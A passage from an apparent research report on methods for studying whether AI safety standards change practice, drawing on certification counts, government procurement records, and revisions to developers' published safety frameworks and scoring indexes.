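ISO has long warned about such swings. ISO (2014) explained that they occur because certifiers report varying numbers, some take part one year but not the next, and new ones join. Kline points out in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that ISO left out its usual comparison with earlier years for 2023. But readers who see only the two totals on a chart will miss these warnings.

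Changes in survey method and in the standards themselves cause further breaks in the data. The ISO 14001 total fell from 362,610 in 2017 to 307,059 in 2018, when the survey's method changed, and Umweltbundesamt marks the figures before and after as not comparable. ISO 45001 certificates rose from 38,654 in 2019 to 190,481 in 2020, according to CQI's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*. ISO 45001 was replacing OHSAS 18001 at the time, so a firm that switched counted as a new adopter even if it had held a safety certificate for a decade.

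Counts of certified sites are no more reliable than counts of certificates. Between 2018 and 2019, the number of energy management certificates rose by 0.9 per cent while the number of sites fell by 10.8 per cent. Mesopartner, a consultancy, takes this as a sign of possible faults in the data collection.

Counts of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could easily show a similar false trend. The survey counts certificates from certifiers whose accreditation body has signed Global ACI's recognition agreement, and Germany's accreditation body became a full member of Global ACI only in September 2026 (Global ACI, 2026). Before comparing German totals for 2025 and 2026, a researcher should check whether both include the same certifiers. Following a fixed list of firms, or counting only certificates from certifiers that report every year, would largely avoid the problem.

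### What linked registries showed about older standards

David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied what happened to employees after their firms adopted ISO 9001. They joined a directory of certified firms to business data and to California's workers' compensation records, then matched adopters with similar firms that had not adopted the standard. The sample contained nearly 1,000 companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving firms, sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings grew faster at adopters. The evidence on safety was weaker, with at most a slight fall in injuries and no clear change in injury costs.

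ISO 9001 has no rules on pay, so the pay gains probably came from better overall business, perhaps because certified firms could sell to customers who require a certificate. But managers who expect their firm to grow also have more reason to pay for certification. Matching firms on past size and industry cannot fully remove this difference in expected growth, because old records do not include a firm's plans.

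A study of OHSAS 18001 measured an outcome much closer to the standard's purpose. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel linked client data from several large certification companies to confidential US government records of workplace injuries. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, they had about 20 per cent fewer injury and illness cases than expected from the comparison group. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the standard's effect by including the earlier advantage.

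*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 US facilities with and without ISO 14001 certification, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of certain chemicals. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for earlier emissions, compliance with environmental law and the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek a certificate. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 is a "weak sword" programme, meaning that it requires outside audits but does not make their results public.

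The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had less encouraging results. US chemical companies set it up after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice, but in its early years the programme did not require outside audits and had no real penalty for members who ignored the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions data from 1987 to 1996. Members did not improve faster, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

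Responsible Care tended to attract dirtier firms, while OHSAS 18001 attracted safer workplaces. Researchers therefore cannot assume that firms adopting an AI standard were already more careful than others. A developer might seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification because it already has good controls, or because a public failure has damaged its reputation.

Improvement followed the two audited standards but not Responsible Care, which gives some support to the idea that outside audits made the difference. However, the studies also covered different industries, periods and kinds of harm. If the idea is right, firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should have better practices, on average, than firms that only declare that they follow it. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups.

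### Symbolic adoption

Researchers use the term "symbolic adoption" for cases where a firm adopts a standard without implementing it. They cannot detect this from a registry alone, because a firm that rebuilt its testing process has the same entry as one that only tidied its paperwork for the auditors.

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann surveyed ISO 14001-certified facilities in the United States about how thoroughly they carried out the standard, and combined the answers with environmental data. Facilities that implemented the standard well improved their environmental performance more than those that implemented it poorly. Managers may have exaggerated in the survey, but that would tend to reduce the measured difference between the groups, so exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the finding.

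An average effect can combine large changes at some firms with none at others. If a standard raises the share of models that firms test by 20 percentage points at half of the certified firms and has no effect at the other half, a study based on the registry will find an average rise of 10 points. A policymaker might conclude that the requirements are too weak, when the real problem is that auditors certified half the firms even though they had changed nothing.

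The reason a firm sought the certificate may help predict which group it belongs to. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* covers 861 responses, mostly from small and European organisations. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, but legal compliance and suppliers' requirements were also reasons. A firm that needs a certificate only to satisfy someone else has less reason to go beyond what the auditors check. Researchers could look for this in AI companies by interviewing testing staff at a sample of certified firms, or by checking whether the firms started hiring testers before the first audit or only started writing policies.

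### What a study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need

The older studies used outcome records that didn't depend on certification, because all plants had to report their emissions and all employers had to record injuries. AI has no equivalent register of how thoroughly developers test their models. The closest equivalents are the risk assessment summaries that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, whether or not they hold a certificate, but very few companies are large enough to be covered.

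The follow-up period is also short. A firm certified in late 2024 will not have its first renewal audit until 2027. A study that starts now can follow early adopters through one or two surveillance audits, which is long enough to see whether they hired staff or changed their documents, but perhaps not whether they caused less harm.

Hospitals, consultancies and software firms that use AI could supply enough ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for a matched comparison like Levine and Toffel's. This would show whether the standard changes how ordinary organisations manage AI, but the result might not apply to the companies that train the most capable models, which are too few to supply a large sample.

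## Procurement records

Some firms seek a certificate because a customer requires one. Private customers seldom publish their contracts, but governments announce much of what they buy and on what conditions. Researchers can use these procurement records to see when buyers began to require a standard and which sellers the requirement affected. For example, if a health ministry first requires ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2027, firms that already sell it software have a new reason to adopt the standard from that month, while firms that sell only to banks do not.

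### US federal records

A federal purchase usually leaves two records. The agency posts a solicitation on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, to invite offers and set the conditions. After choosing a supplier, it files an award record with the supplier's name, the date, the amount and a short description. SAM.gov and USAspending, a Treasury Department site, both publish the award records. Researchers need both records because the solicitation contains the wording about standards and the award record names the supplier.

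The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, says in *FPDS Modernization Happening on July 25, 2025* (2025) that the award data cover all unclassified contract actions above the "micro-purchase" threshold, plus later changes to them of any value. The threshold has been $15,000 for most purchases since October 2025.

Most civilian agencies also publish a yearly inventory of the ways they use AI. It can list AI that no solicitation mentioned, such as a feature a supplier added to a case management system years after the sale. The inventory describes the use rather than the contract, so it will rarely show whether the agency required the supplier to meet a standard.

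| Record | Unit | Identifier | Usual delay | Is the contract text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM.gov solicitations | Notice | Solicitation number | None | Draft terms usually are |
| SAM.gov awards | Contract action (an award or a change to one) | Contract number and supplier ID | Days; 90 days for the Defense Department | No |
| USAspending | Award, with its payments and changes | The same | The same, plus about a day | No |
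| US agency AI inventories | AI use | Varies by agency; some entries give a contract number | Up to a year or more | No |
| Tenders Electronic Daily (EU) | Notice | Notice number; often the supplier's national registration number | About a month after the contract is signed | Tender documents are, often only for a limited time |
| Find a Tender (UK) | Notice | One number for the whole procurement | About a month after the contract is signed | Yes, with redactions, for most contracts above £5 million |
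| Algorithmic transparency records (UK) | Algorithmic tool | Tool name; often the supplier's company number | Varies | No |

Anyone can request a federal contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may take months to respond and may black out pages. The solicitation is a reasonable substitute, though negotiators sometimes change its terms before signing.

Researchers tracking these records over time have to allow for changes in the systems that publish them. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) announced that the search for contract awards had moved from FPDS.gov to SAM.gov in July 2025 and that the old search would close on 24 February 2026. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), an official notice from August, added that the old site's automatic data feed would close before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. A data collection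 program written in 2025 could therefore stop receiving awards, and a researcher might mistake the gap for a fall in AI purchases.

A change of vocabulary could produce a similar false fall. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still use the old term. Searches therefore need both terms, but the new abbreviation, "SI", will also return documents about metric units and systems integrators.

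### European records

Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) publishes notices for public contracts across the EU above minimum values. Since January 2026, the minimum has been €140,000 for most goods and services that central governments buy. TED covers many buyers, so if 15 national health services begin to require the same standard in different years, a researcher can compare sellers in countries that required it early with sellers in countries that required it late. But the notices are short, and the detailed conditions are often on the buyer's own website, where the buyer may remove them after the deadline for offers. The documents also come in many languages.

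Of the three places, the UK is the best for reading final contract terms. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, requires most public bodies to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million, usually within 90 days of signing it. The law also moved new procurements to an expanded version of the Find a Tender website, where one number links all the notices for a procurement, from first to last.

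UK government departments also publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is a template for describing the tools a department uses, not a safety standard for developers. The records can include the name of an outside supplier, how the department tested the tool, and what risks it found. US inventories contain some of this information, but usually in less detail. Departments published few records in the early years, so growth in the number of records mostly reflects better reporting.

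### Federal rules on buying AI

The US government has added several kinds of requirements to its AI purchases since 2025, and only some concern safety. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda and Executive Order with Government Contracts Impacts* (Fuentes, Roth and colleagues, 2025) explains that contractors have to be ready for testing before deployment, impact assessments and continuous monitoring when an agency's use of AI is "high impact". An example would be a system that helps decide who receives a benefit. These requirements apply to one agency's particular use of AI, so a supplier could meet them without anyone testing whether the underlying model can help make a weapon.

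OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has required every federal solicitation for a large language model since December 2025 to include terms on two principles for model behavior, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Department of Energy, 2026). To check compliance, agencies collect documents from suppliers, including model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, tests and limits. A developer might therefore publish a fuller model card to satisfy a rule about political neutrality, and a researcher could easily mistake this for the effect of an AI safety standard.

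OMB also told agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. Sellers therefore became subject to the rule at different times, partly because of extension dates set years earlier. This helps researchers because sellers could hardly have chosen those dates with the rule in mind.

GSA's contract clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) describes the clause's requirements in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or worsens its performance. The government may run automated assessments for safety, bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must also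 make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately.

The table sorts the main demands by purpose:

| Demand | Where it comes from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring of high-impact uses | OMB, April 2025 | Safety and rights |
| Seven-day notice of weaker safety guardrails | GSA clause | Safety |
| Government assessments of the model | GSA clause | Safety, but also truthfulness and political content |
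| Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | OMB, December 2025 | Model behaviour |
| Reasonable efforts to give factual answers | GSA clause | Model behaviour |
| Safeguards for government data | GSA clause | Data security |
| Preference for American-made AI | OMB, April 2025 | Industrial policy |

The law firm Wiley describes further duties in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), such as reporting a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. Neither Wiley's summary nor Will's article mentions a duty to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. In a study of those standards, the clause therefore matters mostly as another possible cause of any change in sellers' practices. The required notices go to the government, so outsiders may never see whether a seller has weakened its guardrails.

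Drafts of the clause were also public well before it took effect. GSA published the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A baseline should therefore end before March 2026. The first draft applied to purchases of AI capabilities in general, whereas the final text covers large language models and products built on them, so the final clause may not cover some firms that prepared for the first draft.

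### From solicitation to seller

A researcher could turn these records into a dataset in six steps:

1. Collect every solicitation that mentions AI, machine learning, large language models, "super intelligence" or the names of well-known AI products. Industry codes are a poor filter because AI products share them with ordinary software.
2. Download the attachments and amendments, and save dated copies. The short notice rarely mentions a standard, which is more likely to appear on page 60 of an attached statement of work.
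3. Search the text for each standard under all its common names. The NIST framework, for example, also appears as "AI RMF" and "NIST AI 100-1".
4. Have two people read every match and separately judge how strongly the document requires the standard.
5. Match each solicitation to its award by number, and then use the supplier's identifier to find its other contracts.
6. For each buyer and standard, record the first date on which a binding requirement appeared, and compare sellers' practices before and after it.

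In the fourth step, the readers could sort the matches into four groups. A *condition* is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep the contract, such as "the contractor shall hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate". A *scored advantage* gives extra points to suppliers that follow the standard. Under a *request for information*, a supplier must describe its approach but is not penalised for a weak answer. A *passing mention* places no demand on the supplier. EU tenders usually include "or equivalent" after the name of a standard. A condition with those words is still binding, but a firm can meet it without adopting that standard.

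Someone has to read the matches from a text search, as GSA's clause shows. Its definition of open-source components refers to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems. A search for "NIST" would therefore match every solicitation that prints the clause, and a chart of the results would show what looks like a surge of interest in NIST standards after October 2026. Solicitations can also include a clause by citing only its number, so researchers should search for "552.239-7001" as well as the clause's wording. The Pentagon issued its own standard language for the OMB principles on 20 October, but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Pentagon buyers may adapt the text. Searches for a few distinctive phrases will find more of these contracts than a search for a whole paragraph.

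The two readers' rate of agreement can overstate their consistency, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each reader labels 85 per cent of the matches as passing mentions and 15 per cent as conditions, and they agree on 90 per cent of all matches. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since the rare conditions matter most, the readers should discuss every disagreement about them and rewrite the instructions if the same dispute keeps coming up.

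Researchers should report the share of AI solicitations that require a safety standard, because the number that do will rise as governments buy more AI, even if buyers become no stricter. To study the effect on sellers, it is safer to start with firms that sold to the agency in the two or three years before the requirement appeared, whether or not they won contracts afterwards. A firm that wins a contract requiring ISO/IEC 42001 may have won because it already had the certificate, in which case the contract changed nothing. Among the earlier sellers, some will have adopted the standard, and others will have stopped bidding for the agency's contracts, which is also an effect of the requirement.

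### What the records leave out

Many agencies buy AI from resellers, and the award record then names the reseller instead of the developer. A search for the developer's name may therefore miss a chatbot licence bought from Carahsoft, a large software reseller. OMB acknowledged a related problem for agencies in its December memo. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that what an agency can learn about a resold model depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the reseller. Product names in solicitations and award descriptions can identify some developers. Federal subcontract data help less, because a reseller's ordinary purchase of licences may not count as a subcontract.

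The requirement may not apply to the developer either. According to Will, contractors must pass the duties in GSA's clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers might therefore have no duties under the clause, even if the agency uses the model every day.

Agencies also place orders under large agreements that GSA has already negotiated, including government-wide deals made through its OneGov programme. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes one that offers discounts on software licences and pilots until September 2028. An agency that orders under such an agreement may never post a solicitation on SAM.gov, in which case the public can see the general terms but not what the agency added. Some orders are also too small to appear in the award data. In August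 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to agencies for $1, far below the $15,000 threshold, so spending would be a poor measure of how much the government used them.

GSA may hold better data on these orders. Its *Clause/Provision Updates for MAS Refresh 31* contains draft changes that would make Transactional Data Reporting mandatory for the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of contracts open to all agencies. Under this reporting system, sellers send GSA details of individual sales, which an agency's own researchers could use to find AI orders that outsiders cannot see.

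Public procurement records omit classified purchases, which matters because military and intelligence agencies are important customers for the most capable models. They usually omit losing bidders too. US award records give the number of offers but not the bidders' names, so a researcher cannot simply compare winners with losers. Firms can list themselves on SAM.gov as interested vendors for some solicitations, and losers sometimes identify themselves by filing a protest, but both sources cover an unrepresentative minority of firms.

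### Green building rules in California

A government requirement may also change what firms sell to other customers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested this with data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Some of the cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The rules in the main comparison did not apply to private developers, so any rise in private use of LEED would be a spillover.

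Cities with such rules were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel sorted cities into bands by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of environmental preferences. They then compared 26 cities that had adopted a rule with 180 in the same bands that had not. The two groups also looked similar on measures not used to match them, including income and the number of solar installations. The main analysis left out the state's four largest cities, which all had rules, because no city without a rule was comparable to them.

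Simcoe and Toffel first checked that the rules had changed the cities' own construction. After adopting a rule, cities registered 0.56 more government buildings for LEED per year than their matched cities did. They also had 2.1 more private registrations per year, which Simcoe and Toffel describe as a 30 per cent increase over the matched sample's average total of 7.4. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals accredited in LEED rose by 9.2 more per year, or 22 per cent, though this estimate was less certain.

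The effects extended to cities that had no rule but bordered one that did. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 of these neighbours with 291 matched cities and found 12 per cent more private registrations and about 10 per cent more accredited professionals in the neighbours. A city council has less influence over permits and attitudes in a neighbouring city than in its own, so some other local policy is less likely to explain the findings. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that builders had been waiting for LEED experts while the experts had been waiting for customers, and that government demand ended the wait.

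Their evidence was weaker when they compared each city before and after its rule. Private registrations grew faster after adoption, but the difference was not statistically significant in the 26 cities. It was significant in neighbouring cities, but accreditations there had already been rising faster before the rules took effect, perhaps because people had heard that the rules were being discussed. Registration shows only that a developer intends to certify a building. The study did not measure energy use, so it cannot show whether the rules helped the environment.

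A similar study of an AI standard would need several dozen buyers that began requiring the standard at different times, and similar buyers that did not require it. US states, large cities and European health services might be numerous enough, but the US federal government is a single buyer. The study would also need a record of private adoption that did not depend on government contracts. Researchers could use certificates, if they checked what each one covers, or counts of trained auditors, which would be the closest match to LEED's accredited professionals.

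Geography would be much less helpful for studying AI developers. An architect in Sacramento works mostly on nearby buildings, but an AI developer sells the same model in many places, so one city's rule could affect all of its customers or none of them. Researchers might instead compare developers by how much they had sold to the governments that adopted the requirement. Spillovers could also be smaller than in construction, where government accounts for a large part of the work and LEED can bring owners higher rents. An AI developer with mostly private customers could make a separate government version of its product and leave the main one unchanged. A study should therefore record which version each contract covers.

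No one appears to have published a count in 2025 or 2026 of government contracts that require an AI safety standard. Even a count for one country and one year would show whether there are enough binding requirements for a study like Simcoe and Toffel's.

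## Safety documents that developers publish

A frontier developer's own safety documents are the closest public evidence of its practices, and they contain much more about how it tests its models than certificates and contracts do. A safety framework sets out rules for all of a company's models. A model report, often called a system card or model card, describes one model and the tests that staff ran on it.

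Both are still statements by the firm, and the firm decides which tests to mention. Even SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not require large developers to describe every test.

### Frameworks, model reports and the duty to publish

Well-known frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework usually defines capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed a threshold and specifies what the developer will do if one has, such as tightening security or delaying release. Because the framework only covers planned tests, a researcher has to read the model report to find out whether the company claims to have run them on a particular model.

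SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, at each release, summaries of their risk assessments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes what developers must do when a framework changes. In California, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Signatories of the EU code must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, attach a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

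These duties can lead developers to publish new documents without changing their practices. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI issued a new version of its framework on 30 December, just before SB 53 took effect on 1 January. A researcher who counted published commitments would see a jump that winter, even if neither company had changed its tests.

### How frameworks change between versions

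Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much a reader could learn about a framework's revision from the developer's own account of it. Zhu searched for every public version of the frameworks of 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and collected 43 framework files and nine related documents, along with the changelogs, announcements and redlines (copies with every edit marked) that the developers published. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments.

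A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without weakening or strengthening it is not. Zhu then classed a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general topic but not what had happened to it, and silent if the account did not mention even the topic.

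Zhu calculated a strict rate of silent changes, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and a lenient rate, which does not. Of the 21 material changes in Microsoft's 2026 revision, for example, three were announced, five were partially announced and 13 were silent. The strict rate is therefore 86 per cent (18 of 21) and the lenient rate is 62 per cent (13 of 21).

Across the eight revisions that came with a changelog or announcement, the strict rate was 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent. The other four revisions were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of them. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The second has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions this change.

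Setting aside new commitments, 75 per cent of material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. However, developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in a single Meta revision. Under the strict definition of a silent change, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, the figures were 33 per cent and 30 per cent. Developers therefore seem to have mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but to have been vaguer about what had changed.

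Redlines show every change to the text, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic published them for five revisions but not for the revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, which made 86 material changes, the most of any revision Zhu traced. Apart from redlines, how developers described their changes made little measurable difference. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than narrative announcements, but eight revisions are too few to rule out chance.

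The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude language models did the first pass and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement was weaker on whether the developer had announced the changes. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, was only about 0.6 on that question, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

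The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. However, the strict rate drops to 49 per cent if each section of a framework counts once. None of these figures measures what companies do, since a company can delete a promise to run a test and still run it.

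### Why researchers need the old versions

A researcher who keeps only the latest framework can misjudge a standard's effect, or even its direction. Microsoft's 2025 framework committed the company to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months. The February 2026 version changed this to at least every 12 months, the same interval the EU code sets for reviews. The changelog mentions only an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations", so the new rules may have led Microsoft to promise less. A researcher with only the 2026 version might instead credit the code with introducing a yearly review.

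Saving one copy of each numbered version can miss changes, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version label. Zhu found nine files replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but Meta's replacement, still labelled version 1.1, changed which models its framework covered and what would stop a release.

Developers can also withdraw old versions of their documents. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not check the changelog's description of the changes.

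### Three scoring exercises

Several groups have already used such documents to score companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing compliance, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent.

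A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company may have good reasons not to publish its defences. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Many of the fourteen companies with full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images got them because they made no models of that type.

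Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about subjects ranging from training data and energy use to safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but only nine indicators stayed the same and the mix of companies changed, so the drop does not measure how much less open companies became. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent in a year (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

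The third exercise relies more on expert judgement. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the control of much more powerful systems. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it is hard to tell from a grade whether the company got worse or the reviewers got stricter.

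| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues; evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency out of 100 (Wan and colleagues; December 2025) | Safety grade (Future of Life Institute; July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | C |
| Google | 77% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | 18 | F |
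| xAI | Not scored | 14 | F |

The rankings differ mainly because they measure different things. IBM leads the transparency index partly because it disclosed its training data, computing power and costs, which have little to do with whether it tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments but scored below average on transparency, where it earned at most three of the 34 points for information about what goes into a model.

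Different indexes can also score the same subject differently. Google met only 20 per cent of the transparency index's risk indicators, against 60 per cent for Anthropic and OpenAI. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute gave all three a C+ for risk assessment. Google may have improved, but the transparency index also gives no credit for risk evaluations published after the release. Averaging the scores would hide these differences, so a researcher should choose the indicators closest to the standard's requirements.

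None of the exercises shows what a standard or commitment caused. Companies that had signed the EU code scored 11 points higher on transparency than non-signatories, but the code came out halfway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues think it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. The signatories were probably more open to begin with. The first companies to sign the White House commitments also scored higher than later signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices matched the commitments better.

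### Turning the documents into data

A researcher studying a particular standard will usually need a new dataset, because existing indicators seldom match the standard's requirements. The researcher should first archive each document, saving the original file, its web address, the publication and capture dates, and any account of what changed. Comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files' contents, makes it easy to detect when a developer has replaced a file but kept its label. Monthly checks would catch many of these replacements, and the Internet Archive can supply some older versions.

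The next step is to split the standard into separate requirements and code each one as present, partial or absent in every version. The instructions need to define "partial" especially carefully, because Zhu's coders disagreed mostly about whether to code something as "announced" or "partially announced". For example, a promise could count as partial if it covers only some models or uses "may" instead of "will".

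Promises and evidence of action belong in separate columns. The codes for an invented developer might look like this:

| Requirement | Promise in the framework | Evidence in the model report |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Present: the firm will test every new model | Partial: named tests and results, but no dates |
| Use qualified testers | Partial: the firm may consult outside experts | Absent |
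| Publish a summary of results | Absent | Present: a summary for each test |

The researcher should record promises and evidence in separate columns, so that a firm that promises tests can be distinguished from one that reports them. The evidence column should also record the source of each claim, because an outside tester's own report is stronger evidence than the developer's summary of it.

As with procurement records, two people should code every document separately, ideally from copies without dates or version numbers, so they cannot tell which texts came after the standard. They should save their original codes before discussing disagreements, and report both the raw agreement and Cohen's kappa. The two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of decisions in Wang and colleagues' White House study, and on 89.4 per cent in Wan and colleagues' transparency index. If each scorer awarded points at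 about the average rate, kappa would be roughly 0.5 for the White House study and 0.75 for the index. A difference of a few points between companies in the White House study could therefore easily come from inconsistent coding.

AI can help with the search. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside human researchers for six companies that did not submit reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Some of what the agent found only looked relevant, so experts still had to check its findings.

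### When companies write for the score

Publishing a score gives companies a reason to write more. Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores and invited corrections. The companies' replies, which included new disclosures, raised scores by an average of 9.7 points. IBM's report also closely followed the format of the researchers' example answers. This is a success for an index that aims to make companies more open. But if a safety standard had come out that summer, someone comparing the draft and final scores might have credited the standard with the rise, even though hardly any of the companies had changed how they built or tested their models.

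IBM, for example, scored zero on protecting model weights in the White House study but met the transparency index's indicator for it a year later. IBM may have improved its security, or it may only have described measures it already had. Wan and colleagues attribute the better results across companies partly to new disclosures made for their index.

Surveys can have the same effect. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies had given the public new information by answering the AI Safety Index's survey for the first time.

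Researchers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to indicators that a company can't satisfy with a written statement alone. In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high overall as the others. But on six indicators that depend on something anyone can inspect, such as released code or model weights, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. Much of the overall gap therefore probably came from what the companies chose to write down, although those that wrote reports also seem to have been somewhat more open in general.

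### Checking the text against the model and the logs

Outside testers can check claims about a finished model. If a report gives the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests, testers with access to the same version can run similar requests and compare the results. They would learn much more if developers published their test materials, but of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation.

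Testing a model after release cannot show whether the developer tested it beforehand. An auditor would need access to dated logs, the staff who ran the tests and the record of the release decision. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported that both companies were calling for external checks while developing private oversight systems. Such checks would help researchers most if the auditors published which claims they had examined and which had failed.

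An auditor could check a random sample of claims instead of every sentence. If a model report makes 40 checkable claims and eight are false, an auditor who picks ten at random has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. The developer must not know in advance which claims will be picked. The auditor should also use the framework that applied on the release date, because the current version may have dropped a promise that applied then.

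## Job postings and patents

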